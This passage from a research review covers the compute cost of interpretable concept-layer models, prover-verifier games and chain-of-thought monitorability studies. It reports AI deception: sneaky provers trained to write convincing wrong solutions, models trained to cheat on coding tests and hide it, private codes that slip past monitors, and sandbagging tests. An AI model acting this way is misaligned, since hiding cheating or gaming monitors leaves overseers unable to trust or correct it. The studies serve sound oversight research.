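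The paper's table of results gives the exponents but not the heights of the curves, which are needed to calculate the multiplier. The table below therefore assumes a multiplier of 2 at 10²⁰ operations and shows how it would change with the number of operations. Steerling used 7.6 × 10²² operations.

| Loss exponent, without → with concepts | At 10²⁰ operations (assumed) | At Steerling's compute | At 10²⁶ operations |
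|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, as published: 0.060 → 0.070 | 2.0 | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| Diffusion, as published: 0.053 → 0.072 | 2.0 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Equal exponents | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Autoregressive, slightly worse with concepts: 0.060 → 0.058 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.2 |

A multiplier below 1 would mean the concept layer saves compute. By 10²⁶ operations, a diffusion model with concepts would need a twentieth as much compute as an ordinary one, which is not credible, and Madsen and colleagues don't claim it. They attribute the steeper exponents to a bias in the smallest models, where a library of fixed size takes up most of the network. The concept layer holds 89% of the parameters when the rest of the model has about 10 million, but only 4% in Steerling. By their formula, its share of training compute falls from about two-thirds to about 3%. Part of the concept models' faster improvement comes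 from this shrinking overhead, and that part will stop once almost no overhead is left.

The fitted loss floors are another warning sign. Adding concepts lowers the fitted floor from 1.857 to 1.193 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) for autoregressive models, and from 2.658 to 1.942 nats for diffusion models. A concept layer should not make text that much more predictable, so the experiment is probably too small to locate the floor.

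The compute range is also narrower than the paper's "three orders of magnitude" suggests. Its appendix lists budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations for the ordinary families and from 10¹⁹ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ for the concept families. The largest budget is about 50 times the smallest, and the two kinds of model overlap over only about a tenfold range. Steerling extends the range past three orders of magnitude, but it has no ordinary counterpart of the same size.

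The experiment is therefore good evidence against a steeply growing cost in small models, but it can't distinguish a constant multiplier from one that grows slowly. Even the 0.058 in the last row of the table lies within the 90% interval for ordinary autoregressive models.

The overhead falls as models grow if the library stays the same size. However, Madsen and colleagues hope to reach millions of concepts, and larger models presumably need more concepts for the same coverage. With the present design, a library of one million named concepts would take almost as much compute as the rest of an 8-billion-parameter model. A more compact design, like the one already used for the unnamed concepts, could reduce this.

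### What passes outside the named concepts

In the finished model, the concept layer describes h without restricting what it can contain. The residual ε is defined as whatever the concepts fail to capture, so the three parts always add up to h. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* is therefore wrong to say that the layer "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts". Training does apply some pressure, by randomly dropping the residual part of the time so that the model has to predict without it.

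Madsen and colleagues tested a strict version with no residual, in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its loss stayed well above the normal version's. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose sensible endings to short passages, it levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% for the normal version and 25% for guessing. They kept the residual, partly because they did not know how this drop in performance would compound at larger scale. A strict legibility requirement would impose that drop, but the scaling experiment does not measure it.

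Even the version without a residual is less strict than it sounds, because it still has the unnamed concepts. The paper's main measure of coverage, concept contribution, is

(|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

Steerling scores 0.876 before instruction tuning (the stage that teaches a model to follow requests) and 0.893 after it, so the residual accounts for 11% to 12% of the total size of the contributions. The rest comes from named and unnamed concepts, but the score doesn't measure how much comes from each. A model that made every prediction through unnamed concepts alone would score 1. Someone could inspect and label those concepts afterwards, but sparse autoencoders require the same work.

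The team also accepted lower coverage to save compute. Storing the unnamed concepts in compressed form made that part of the model about 15 times smaller but lowered concept contribution from about 0.90 to 0.80 in small-scale tests.

The 32 layers below the concept layer are an ordinary transformer. The concept layer shows which concepts contributed to the next word, but not how the model arrived at them. If Steerling recommends a medicine, a reader might see that concepts about heart disease raised the score of the medicine's name, but not whether the model considered the patient's other prescriptions. The guarantee from Madsen and colleagues covers specific questions about an output, and they say they do not claim that the whole model is understandable.

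A forum post titled *Steerling-8B* objects that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. This objection doesn't apply to the last step because, by the formula, changing a named concept's activation there while holding everything else fixed changes the logits by a known amount. The objection is stronger for the earlier layers, which could determine the answer by other means and activate concepts that fit it.

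The team tested how much control the concepts give by steering the model, which means adding a concept's direction to its activity. A language model then scored the resulting text from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept and for quality. After the main stage of training, steering scored higher than naming the concept in the prompt on presence (1.07 versus 0.91) but lower on quality (0.97 versus 1.59). About a third of the concepts never activated at any strength. Further training that included steering raised its scores to 1.25 for presence and 1.06 for quality. Its combined score was then 1.148, still slightly below the 1.156 that prompting had achieved on the earlier version.

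### Do larger models use the concepts better?

The claim that interpretability improves with scale is based on concept contribution and three other measures. All four improved with compute in both families. Madsen and colleagues also fitted curves to the small models' scores and used those curves to predict Steerling's scores.

| Measure | What it tests | Predicted for Steerling | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
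| Concept loss (lower is better) | Whether the model detects the concepts that Atlas assigned to a passage | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | Whether named and unnamed concepts carry separate information | 2.16 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution (0 to 1) | How much of the output comes from concepts of either kind, not the residual | 0.915 | 0.876 |
| Known concept alignment (1 to 5) | Whether the words a named concept promotes match its label | 3.87 | 3.77 |

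The concept loss is less informative than the exact match suggests. It averages over all 33,732 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any one passage. If the annotator assigns about eight concepts per passage, as it did on held-out text, a model that gave every concept the same small probability would have a loss of about 0.0023.

Whether Steerling did better than expected on independence depends on which forecast is used. It beat the forecast based on compute alone, which Madsen and colleagues report as a favourable surprise. But when they fitted model size and training text separately, which explained more of the variation among the small models, the forecast was 0.62. Steerling's score was much worse, at 1.55, and rose to 2.86 after instruction tuning. Concept contribution was worse than the compute-based forecast, with a residual share of 12.4% rather than the predicted 8.5%,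 but slightly better than the more detailed forecast.

Of the four measures, alignment comes closest to measuring whether a person could understand the model, and training never rewards it directly, so its improvement is encouraging. But Mistral-Small scores alignment, and it also tagged the original text and named the concepts. A test with human judges across model sizes would be more convincing. Alignment improves mostly with more training text, while concept loss and independence improve mostly with more parameters, so a developer can't get the best score on all four measures with a single split of compute between the two.

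These trends concern models that already have a concept layer. They show that larger models make better use of it, but not that an ordinary model becomes easier to read as it grows.

### The 8-billion-parameter test

Steerling's measured loss was 2.72 nats. A curve with a loss floor, fitted to the small models, predicted 2.61, which was 0.11 too low. A curve without a floor predicted 2.25, which was 0.47 too low. The supposed advantage of concepts rests on the exponent of 0.072 from the curve without a floor, so Steerling's loss shows that the rapid improvement did not continue.

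Even the gap of 0.11 nats matters, because according to the published fits, models on the better curve would have reached a loss of 2.72 with roughly a third of the compute that Steerling used. The concept layer may not be responsible for the gap, since the team masked too much of the text late in training and used different data from that of the small models. From 10²⁰ operations up to Steerling's budget, the concept models' loss fell with an average exponent of about 0.043, slower than the 0.053 fitted to small diffusion models without concepts. Models without concepts would probably also improve more slowly at larger scale, but Guide Labs would have to train one of Steerling's size to find out by how much.

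Madsen and colleagues compare Steerling with six open models that other developers trained on 2 to 16 times as much compute. Steerling averages 51.6% across seven benchmarks and the other six average 57.8%, which is the basis for the claim that Steerling comes within about 10% of them. It beats Llama 2 7B (48.2%) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3%) but is well behind OLMo 2 7B (67.3%). The gap is wider after instruction tuning, when Steerling averages 33.6% on six benchmarks, about a quarter below the mean of the five models in that comparison.

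These results show that a model with a concept layer can be useful. They aren't enough to calculate a compute multiplier, because the models differ in their data, architecture and training methods as well as in legibility. A newer model with a concept layer can outperform an older model trained on more compute, even if the concept layer hurts its performance.

### Commercial interest and outside checks

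Guide Labs has a financial interest in the answer. Julius Adebayo, who supervised the paper, is its chief executive, and it serves Steerling to users through a product called Clarity. Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?* reports that the company has raised $9 million in seed funding. In *Interpretable Intelligence*, Adebayo presents Steerling as a demonstration of the company's approach. But the team also publishes unfavourable results, including the failed steering and the damage from removing the residual, which makes the paper more credible.

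Outsiders can examine the released model more easily than they can check the scaling claim. Guide Labs released the software for running Steerling but not the code for training it, so anyone repeating the comparison behind that claim would have to rebuild much of the system.

*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested the released model by replacing Steerling's predicted concept activations with chosen values. It concludes overall that interpretability methods cannot correct a language model's errors even when the right information is present inside the model. The study describes all 33,732 concepts as medical, when only 8% are, so it may have misjudged what the interventions could do. It also examines how useful the concepts are at one model size, not how their cost changes with scale.

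*Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) describes Steerling as the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design. It is still far from the frontier. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open model of 2024, or 500 times Steerling's total. At that scale, the slightly worse exponent in the last row of the multiplier table would raise the multiplier for legibility by a further 24%, while a strict bottleneck could raise it far more.

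## Prover–verifier games: training models to write solutions people can check

Steerling's concept layer shows which ideas contributed to a word, but someone deciding whether to trust an answer may care more about the argument the model writes for it. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, July 2024) measured how much accuracy a model loses when it is trained to make such arguments easy to check. The OpenAI team trained models from the GPT-4 family to solve grade-school mathematics problems. The model trained to write checkable solutions got fewer answers right than one trained only to be correct, and the team called this loss a legibility tax. The term builds on *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), where Jan Leike, who also co-authored the 2024 paper, defined a performance tax as any performance a model loses through alignment.

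Kirchner and colleagues define legibility narrowly. A solution is legible if a reader can tell whether it is correct, regardless of how the model arrived at it.

### Correct answers that are hard to check

The team started with a model that had some training on human-written derivations. They then applied reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of outputs that earn high rewards. When they rewarded the model only for correct final answers, accuracy rose, but the solutions grew longer as the model solved each question in several ways. Late in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible.

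OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) measured legibility by giving 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was correct, without a calculator or scratch paper. They made nearly 16,000 judgements on a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions. They made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model couldn't solve reliably, where checking matters most. Some of this decline may reflect length, since 45 seconds is not long enough to read a solution that works through the problem several times.

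### A prover, a verifier and deliberate mistakes

The remedy was a game between two models. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scores how likely they are to be correct. Each round has two stages:

1. The verifier trains on correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems and learns to score the correct ones higher.
2. The prover trains against that verifier in two roles, which its instructions assign at random. In the helpful role, it should write correct solutions that score highly. In the sneaky role, it should write *incorrect* solutions that score highly.

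For the main experiment, let s be a solution's score minus the average score of the prover's other attempts at the same problem in the same role. The reward is then

- s, if s is positive and the solution suits the role
- −s, if s is positive and the solution does not suit the role
- −1, if s is zero or negative

A helpful prover therefore loses more for a wrong solution the more convincing it is.

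Both models go back to their original weights after each round, but the verifier's next training set includes the prover's latest solutions. A trick that worked in one round is therefore less likely to work in the next. Sneaky solutions contained obvious mistakes in early rounds but were mostly sound in later ones. In one later example, two flatmates need paint for 1,150 square feet, and each gallon covers 400. The solution sets up the division correctly but gives the answer as 3.25 instead of 2.875. The total therefore includes four gallons instead of three, and each flatmate's share is $25 too high.

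The sneaky role seems to matter. When the team dropped the roles and rewarded only high scores, the verifier became somewhat more robust, but people did not get significantly better at judging the solutions. This evidence is weak because it comes from a pilot with ten people, who judged the rounds in order over a month and may have learned or tired. Another version of the reward, which put correctness ahead of a high score, also worked worse. The team suspects that the two roles developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to spot errors.

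### Half the gain in accuracy

By the end of the main experiment, people judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as the initial model's. This surprised the team, because the game had rewarded legibility to a small model, not to people. The helpful prover was also much more accurate than the initial model, but OpenAI reports that it improved only half as much as a model trained for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the final accuracies as 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for correctness, which would imply that the initial model's accuracy was roughly 40%.

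Leike suggested a more useful unit than percentage points for measuring lost performance, which is the extra compute a model needs at run time to make up for it. If a developer always has to generate two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If the legible prover's attempts were independent and someone could always pick out a correct one, two attempts would raise its accuracy from 60% to 84%, more than recovering the 20 percentage points it had lost. The legibility tax would then be at most 100%. The real figure is probably higher, because attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. On about a third of the problems, 128 attempts were either all correct or all incorrect.

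Kirchner and colleagues think the legibility tax may arise partly because the prover's solution was both its working and its explanation to the reader. Training the solution to be readable may therefore have limited the working. If so, their measurement overstates how much accuracy a model must lose to be legible. The helpful prover's accuracy also fell towards the end of each round, possibly because the helpful and sneaky provers were the same network.

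### How large the verifier has to be

In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Training behaved similarly with larger verifiers, up to about a sixtieth of the prover's compute, and within this range larger verifiers were harder to fool. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and produced weak provers with poor legibility. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become more robust over the rounds, and the prover's solutions became accurate but hard to read.

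The team can't rule out poor training settings at the two extremes, but also suggests more fundamental causes. A very small verifier may be unable to check the work, while a prover similar in size to the verifier can more easily anticipate the verifier's mistakes.

These tests varied the size of the verifier, not the prover, so they don't show whether the legibility tax rises or falls as the prover grows. They do suggest a problem for larger models. If a useful verifier needs at least about a thousandth of the prover's compute, it has to grow with the prover, while people's ability to check solutions stays the same. Eventually the verifier could follow arguments that people can't, and training against it might no longer produce solutions that people can check.

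The experiment also used only one family of models and only grade-school problems. These problems have standard solutions and known answers, and most adults could solve them unaided. The results may not carry over to work beyond the reader's ability, or to fields without answer keys for training.

### A separate model to explain the answer

Kirchner and colleagues proposed letting one model work without constraints and training a second to turn its answer into a readable solution. Kim and Lee tested this on similar problems with much smaller models. They trained a 7-billion-parameter solver only for correctness, then trained a "translator" of the same size to write solutions that a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier could check.

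| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Ordinary prover–verifier game | 22.3% |
| Solver with a separate translator | 56.9% |

The translator nearly eliminated the loss of accuracy, but running a second model on every answer costs money. Kim and Lee did not test the translator's solutions on people. They report only that the solutions generally became shorter and more structured.

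In the ordinary game, Kim and Lee's prover kept about 27% of the gain in accuracy, compared with half in OpenAI's experiment. The two experiments differ in much more than size, so this comparison doesn't establish that the legibility tax is lower for larger models. Kim and Lee's verifier had about a fifth as many parameters as the prover, a far smaller gap than in OpenAI's successful runs. They also suggest that their prover may have lost accuracy because it had no chance to reason before writing the proof.

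Using a translator also loses coverage of the solver's reasoning. The translator only has to reach the same answer as the solver, so it can write a clean argument that has little to do with how the solver got there. Such an argument is enough for a reader who wants to check a sum, but not for an overseer who wants to know why a model took some action.

### Rewarding informative reasoning

Monitoring a model through its chain of thought works only if that reasoning is informative. Rewarding reasoning for looking acceptable can make it less informative, because the model can learn to keep the bad behaviour and leave it out of the text. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) instead reward reasoning that helps to predict the output, without using a reader's verdict. They aim to improve monitorability, meaning how well a reader, human or machine, can tell what a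 model is doing from its reasoning.

For each prompt x, the model writes several chains of thought z₁ to zₙ, each followed by an output o₁ to oₙ. The reward for the i-th pair is

rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) · [ log p(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log( (1/n) · Σₖ p(oᵢ | x, zₖ) ) ]

Here p is the probability the model gives to the output after reading the prompt and a chain of thought, and |oᵢ| is the output's length. The reward is high when an output is much more likely after its own chain of thought than after the other chains. The reward is zero if the model would give the same output whatever chain it had written. Capping the reward for the best chains concentrates training on the least informative ones.

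A model could exploit this reward by developing a private code in which harmless-looking phrases stand for particular outputs. To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues penalize the model when its outputs after a given chain of thought differ too much from the original model's.

They applied the method to GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI with about 120 billion parameters. A language model scored the reasoning on the legibility and coverage scales introduced by Emmons and colleagues, and they combined the two scores into one. The table shows the results under the looser of two limits on how far outputs could change.

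| Test | Median reasoning length (tokens) | Monitorability (out of 4) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond, difficult science | 881 → 1,269 | 3.79 → 3.84 | 50.4% → 49.6% |
| MMLU-Pro, 14 academic subjects | 258 → 347 | 3.96 → 3.97 | 78.6% → 79.0% |
| AIME, competition mathematics | 2,646 → 3,331 | 3.87 → 3.88 | 77.9% → 80.8% |

The model lost little or no accuracy, but its reasoning became 26% to 44% longer and its scores rose only slightly. It had little room to improve on this scale. The gains may also be unreliable, because elsewhere the paper reports a score of 3.66 on the science questions, instead of 3.84, for what appears to be the same trained model.

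The method was more useful on reasoning that earlier training had damaged. When Anwar and colleagues first trained GPT-OSS-120B to be brief, its median reasoning on the science questions shrank from 881 tokens to 261, monitorability fell to 3.48, and accuracy fell to 44.3%. Rewarding informative reasoning then recovered 56% of the lost monitorability. Median length rose to 384 tokens and accuracy to 46.6%. A developer who has already shortened a model's reasoning may therefore be able to restore much of its monitorability with relatively few extra tokens.

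Another experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model already trained to cheat on programming tests and hide it. The new training cut cheating from 86% of solutions to 27% and raised the share of cheats that a monitor caught from 1.4% to 37%. Without the penalty on changed outputs, the monitor caught 55% of cheats but wrongly flagged 20% of non-cheating solutions, compared with 4% with the penalty. All of these experiments used models that researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor.

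Anwar and colleagues used models with 7, 20 and 120 billion parameters, but the tasks differed too much to show how the cost changes with size. The 20-billion-parameter model's reasoning on ethical questions grew from about 33 sentences to 61, while the largest model's reasoning on science questions grew from 71 to 115. The 20-billion-parameter model would have looked worse after more training, since it wrote about 109 sentences by step 100. After seeing this, the team chose to report its results at step 50.

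Measured gains in monitorability also depend on which score is used. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, trained models in three other ways to describe how hints and other additions to a prompt affected them. They showed that a common score can exaggerate how often a monitor detects these effects, because the model might have given the same answer without the addition.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives a certain answer 80% of the time with a hint and 40% without it. When the model gives that answer with the hint, the hint might be the cause only half the time. If a monitor reports the hint's influence in 60% of these cases, it could have caught as few as a fifth of the ones the hint caused, though the common score is calculated as if it caught them all.

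All three training methods generally improved both the best-case and worst-case scores, but not on every task. When Fu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with one of the methods and tested it on logic problems with suggested answers, the best-case score rose by 12 points and the worst-case score fell by 6. A developer who reported only the best-case score would appear to have made the model easier to monitor, even though detection might have become worse.

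## GPT-5-generation tests: how model size and reasoning length affect readability

Before developers trained models to reason at length, researchers were asking whether larger models depended less on their written reasoning. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested Anthropic chat models that wrote about four sentences of reasoning when told to think step by step. Those models are long out of date, but the paper's result on model size still shapes the debate.

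The team checked whether the model's answer changed when they cut its reasoning short, or inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the text to reach it. The team also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, in case the model only needed more computing time, and had another model reword it, in case the exact phrasing carried hidden information. The dots didn't improve accuracy and rewording barely lowered it, which suggests that any benefit came from the text's meaning.

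How much the model relied on its written reasoning varied by task. Removing the reasoning changed a 175-billion-parameter model's answers more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% on three sets of school science questions. A 13-billion-parameter model changed its answers more often than the 175-billion-parameter one on seven of the eight tasks. On addition problems, models relied on the reasoning less as they grew and more as the sums got harder. Larger models can presumably work out more of the answers without writing anything.

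The measure is flawed for small models. A weak model that nearly always picks option A will give the same answer with or without reasoning, so it appears to ignore its reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) corrected for such preferences, and the small models no longer appeared to ignore their reasoning. The corrected measure also tracked accuracy closely, so it may mostly reflect how often a model already knows the answer.

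Newer models show a similar pattern on questions that test knowledge. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained probes to predict the final answer from the internal activity of DeepSeek-R1-family models as they reasoned about exam questions. At the start of the reasoning, the probes were more accurate in larger models than in smaller ones, although the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter models differed little. Much of the text that followed may not have helped the models reach their answers.

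### When a model needs its written steps

The trend reverses on a task that models can't do without writing out intermediate steps. In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) had models track four letters in four boxes through a series of swaps, writing out the contents of every box after each swap. Xin then replaced one written step with a wrong but possible arrangement and let the model continue. Because each later state follows from the earlier ones, Xin could calculate which answer a model would give if it relied on the altered step.

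| Qwen3 model (parameters) | Answer follows the altered step | Same, where the model's own steps had been right | Accuracy without written steps, 2 swaps | Accuracy without written steps, 4 or more swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 18% | 44% | 9% | 4% |
| 1.7 billion | 85% | 86% | 23% | 5% |
| 4 billion | 91% | 91% | 46% | 5% |
| 8 billion | 94% | 94% | 45% | 5% |
| 14 billion | 100% | 100% | 58% | 4% |

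Guessing would be right about 4% of the time, so none of these models could follow four or more swaps without writing out the steps. Across 25 models from four families, those that were better at the task also relied more on the text (a correlation of 0.99). Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since a model that can't track the boxes can't carry an altered step forward either. But among the more capable models, reliance still rose with size when Xin counted only problems where the model's own steps had been right.

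These results are compatible with those of Lanham and colleagues. Larger models got much better at solving two-swap problems without writing out steps, so the set of problems they can solve that way grows. The altered-step test may also overstate how much models rely on their written steps, because the required format restates every box on every line, which makes the model more likely to continue from the last line. The largest model had only 14 billion parameters, and Xin ran the Qwen3 models with their longer reasoning mode switched off.

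### OpenAI's tests of monitorability

A model can depend on its reasoning without revealing what an overseer wants to know. In December 2025, OpenAI published tests of whether a monitor, usually another language model, can find that information. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) summarises the work, and the full paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, appeared at ICML 2026. There are 13 evaluations in 24 environments, of three kinds:

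- Intervention tests change something in the model's situation, for example by adding a hint. The monitor has to find evidence in the reasoning that the change affected the model's behaviour.
- Process tests use problems with only a few valid solutions, such as a proof that needs one of a few theorems. Experts list the possible routes, and the monitor has to identify the one the model took.
- Outcome-property tests use behaviour that researchers can check independently, such as cheating on a coding task. The monitor has to predict from the reasoning or actions whether it occurred.

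OpenAI tested its own reasoning models, including o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 Thinking. It also tested three models from other developers that show their full reasoning: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small DeepSeek R1 model. Most leading models were fairly easy to monitor, and in almost every setting the reasoning was far more informative than the actions and answers alone. One clear exception was the very low monitorability on Scruples, a test of whether a model's reasoning reveals that it is telling users what they want to hear.

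### The g-mean² score

OpenAI scores a monitor on how often it catches the behaviour and how often it correctly clears a model that did nothing of the kind. The score, g-mean², is the square of the geometric mean of these two rates, which is simply their product:

g-mean² = (share of real cases flagged) × (share of other cases cleared)

In a hypothetical example, a model cheats in 50 of 1,000 coding tasks, and a monitor flags 40 of those and clears 855 of the other 950. Its g-mean² is the share of cheating it flags times the share of other tasks it clears, or 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that never flags anything would be right more often (95% of the time versus 89.5%), but its g-mean² would be zero. Flagging at random scores at most 0.25.

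The score doesn't measure the work of checking flagged runs. In this example, 95 of the 135 flagged runs involve no cheating, but someone still has to check them. If cheating were ten times rarer, the score would stay at 0.72, but about 96% of the flags would be false alarms.

In intervention tests, OpenAI allows for answers the model would have given anyway, the problem that Fu and colleagues raised. It runs each problem many times with and without the change and calculates

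share of cases the change accounts for = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

where p₁ and p₀ are how often the behaviour occurs with and without it. Small samples make this unreliable. If a hint has no effect at all, chance will still make p₁ larger than p₀ on about half of the problems, and the monitor then loses marks for missing an influence that never existed.

Guan, Wang and colleagues introduced a correction in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (April 2026). For each problem, they take 30 samples with the change and 30 without, then use 60% of them to decide whether the effect is large enough to count and the rest to calculate the score. This way, the luck that helps a problem pass doesn't affect its score. OpenAI added corrected results to its published safety reports for o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

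### Longer reasoning

Models that reason for longer tend to be easier to monitor, since the monitor has more evidence. OpenAI also found that larger monitors generally did better, and that reasoning monitors improved when they spent more time on the task. Their accuracy rose faster with extra time when they had the chain of thought than when they had only actions and answers.

A developer can also get more reasoning from a model after it has answered, by asking follow-up questions. OpenAI tested this with questions such as whether the model had used a hint in a meaningful way, with the original reasoning still in view. This improved monitorability, especially for models that had reasoned briefly. It helped less when the monitor saw only the model's reply without the new reasoning, so the private reasoning revealed more than the replies to the user. A developer can limit the extra computation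 by using the method only in suspicious cases, but OpenAI tried only a few questions and calls the results preliminary.

### More reinforcement learning

Across two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. OpenAI cautions that this is only two runs and that much larger ones could behave differently. Reinforcement learning could plausibly make reasoning less informative, because limits on length reward a model for writing less and because a model may learn to avoid mentioning things that tend to precede a low reward.

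The score on a test of sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, dropped late in one of these runs, which seemed to show harm. Guan and colleagues traced the drop to noise. By then the model had almost stopped sandbagging, so most of the supposed cases were ordinary wrong answers. With the correction, too few valid problems remain to report a score from about step 600 onward. That removes the evidence of a decline but leaves the end of the run unmeasured. Other tests will also run short of valid cases as models misbehave less often.

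### Model size and the monitorability tax

To isolate the effect of size, OpenAI pretrained models with amounts of compute that varied by a factor of 100, then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. It ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort. Larger models are usually more capable at the same effort, so OpenAI compared monitorability at equal capability, measured by the average pass rate on three standard benchmarks.

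At a given level of capability, a large model that reasoned briefly was generally harder to monitor than a smaller one that reasoned for longer. The larger model does more computation per token, so more of its work can happen without appearing in the text. A developer could run a smaller model at high effort instead of a large one at low effort and get similar capability with reasoning that is easier to monitor.

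OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for what a developer gives up by choosing a smaller model that reasons for longer over a large model at low effort. The smaller model uses more compute than the large model does at low effort. If the developer instead spent the same compute on making the large model reason for longer, the large model would be slightly more capable.

The extra compute depends on how many more tokens the smaller model has to write. For models that use all their parameters on every token,

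compute ratio = (small model's parameters / large model's parameters) × (small model's tokens / large model's tokens)

If OpenAI increased parameters and training text in equal proportion, as developers commonly do, a hundredfold range in pretraining compute means a tenfold range in parameters. The smallest model could then write ten times as many tokens as the largest for the same inference compute. Since OpenAI reports that trading model size for longer reasoning raises inference compute, the token count must have grown by a larger factor than the parameter count shrank. The table gives the ratio for some illustrative cases.

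| Size of the smaller model | Compute at 5 times the tokens | At 10 times | At 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the larger model | 2.5× | 5× | 15× |
| One fifth | 1× | 2× | 6× |
| One tenth | 0.5× | 1× | 3× |

These ratios don't include the extra compute that attention needs on very long texts. They also don't include the time a user waits, which OpenAI also omits. A user may accept three times the compute but not an answer that takes many times as long.

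The evidence for the trade is only suggestive. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one was noticeably off the trend in monitorability. The capability benchmarks were close to the training tasks, so a smaller model that matches a larger one on competition mathematics might fall behind on unfamiliar work. The trade is also least useful at the frontier, because when a developer needs everything its largest model can do at full effort, a smaller model may be unable to match it.

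Studies that compare models as released, without matching their capability, find little effect from size. *Lie to Me* (2026) measured the faithfulness of 12 reasoning models and found that the number of parameters active on each token explained only 7% of the variation. The two highest scores, 89.9% and 84.9%, came from models with 37 billion and 5.1 billion active parameters, while two models with 32 billion scored 81.0% and 56.3%. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) also found no effect from size and argues that the written steps matter because of reinforcement learning for reasoning. This held for models from OpenAI and DeepSeek but not for Grok or Gemini.

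Larger models may improve more with training. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a monitor could tell when planted cues had influenced Qwen3 models. Before training, the monitor's G-mean was 35% (about 0.12 when squared) for both the 4-billion- and 235-billion-parameter models, which is worse than guessing. Training raised it to 61% (0.37) for the smaller model and 70% (0.49) for the larger. However, the largest model did not clearly beat one with 30 billion parameters, so most of the benefit from size may come below that point.

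### Garbled reasoning

A monitor can fail because the reasoning omits something important (poor coverage) or is unreadable (poor legibility). Emmons and colleagues scored coverage and legibility separately. OpenAI's score combines the two, so it can't show whether the language itself is deteriorating.

There are signs that models' writing sometimes becomes hard to read. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reproduces a sample of GPT-5's reasoning that the testing organisation METR uncovered during an evaluation. It includes the fragments "But forging above" and "Ear illusions" just before an orderly "Now final code steps". A milder form is the clipped jargon of Anthropic's Claude models, which irritates users enough that someone built a translator. It turns "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" into "Only owners can merge."

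Strange text may still be useful to the model. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2025 paper by Jose, who found that removing the illegible parts of reasoning considerably lowered performance. By contrast, when Lanham and colleagues reworded the reasoning of the 2023 models, the answers hardly got worse. But Jose removed text instead of rewording it, and cutting passages out of a long argument could disrupt a model even if the passages meant nothing.

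Sullivan and Koller attribute drift in the reasoning's language to reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers. This training doesn't directly reward or penalize the reasoning, so the language can drift without limit as long as the answers stay correct. Training on written examples limits drift because the model has to imitate the reasoning as well as the answer.

Sullivan and Koller tested three small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on grade-school mathematics. To measure how easy the reasoning was to follow, they had other small models guess each final answer from part of it, without seeing the question. For Llama and Gemma, which could hardly do the task before training, reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after training on examples, even at similar accuracy. For Qwen, which could already solve many of the problems, there was almost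 no difference. They conclude that language drifts when a model has to discover new behaviour, which is also what developers want frontier models to do in training.

Separate training runs of Llama and Gemma also diverged. Copies that differed only in their random starting conditions were worse at following one another's reasoning after reinforcement learning than after training on examples. If this holds for large models, a developer can't rely on one copy to explain another's reasoning. But the experiment used one dataset and weak readers, and its models were too similar in size to show whether larger ones diverge more.

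Sullivan and Koller offer a proof that developers cannot limit language drift without limiting performance, but their definition of drift covers answers as well as reasoning. If people occasionally say that 2 + 2 is 5, a model that never does so has, by this definition, drifted infinitely far from human language, however plainly it explains itself. They acknowledge that the drift in their proof can come entirely from the answers, and they have not yet tested the claim by experiment. Better evidence comes from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which switched between English and Chinese as it reasoned. Penalising the switching made the reasoning more readable but lowered performance, though this was measured on only one model.

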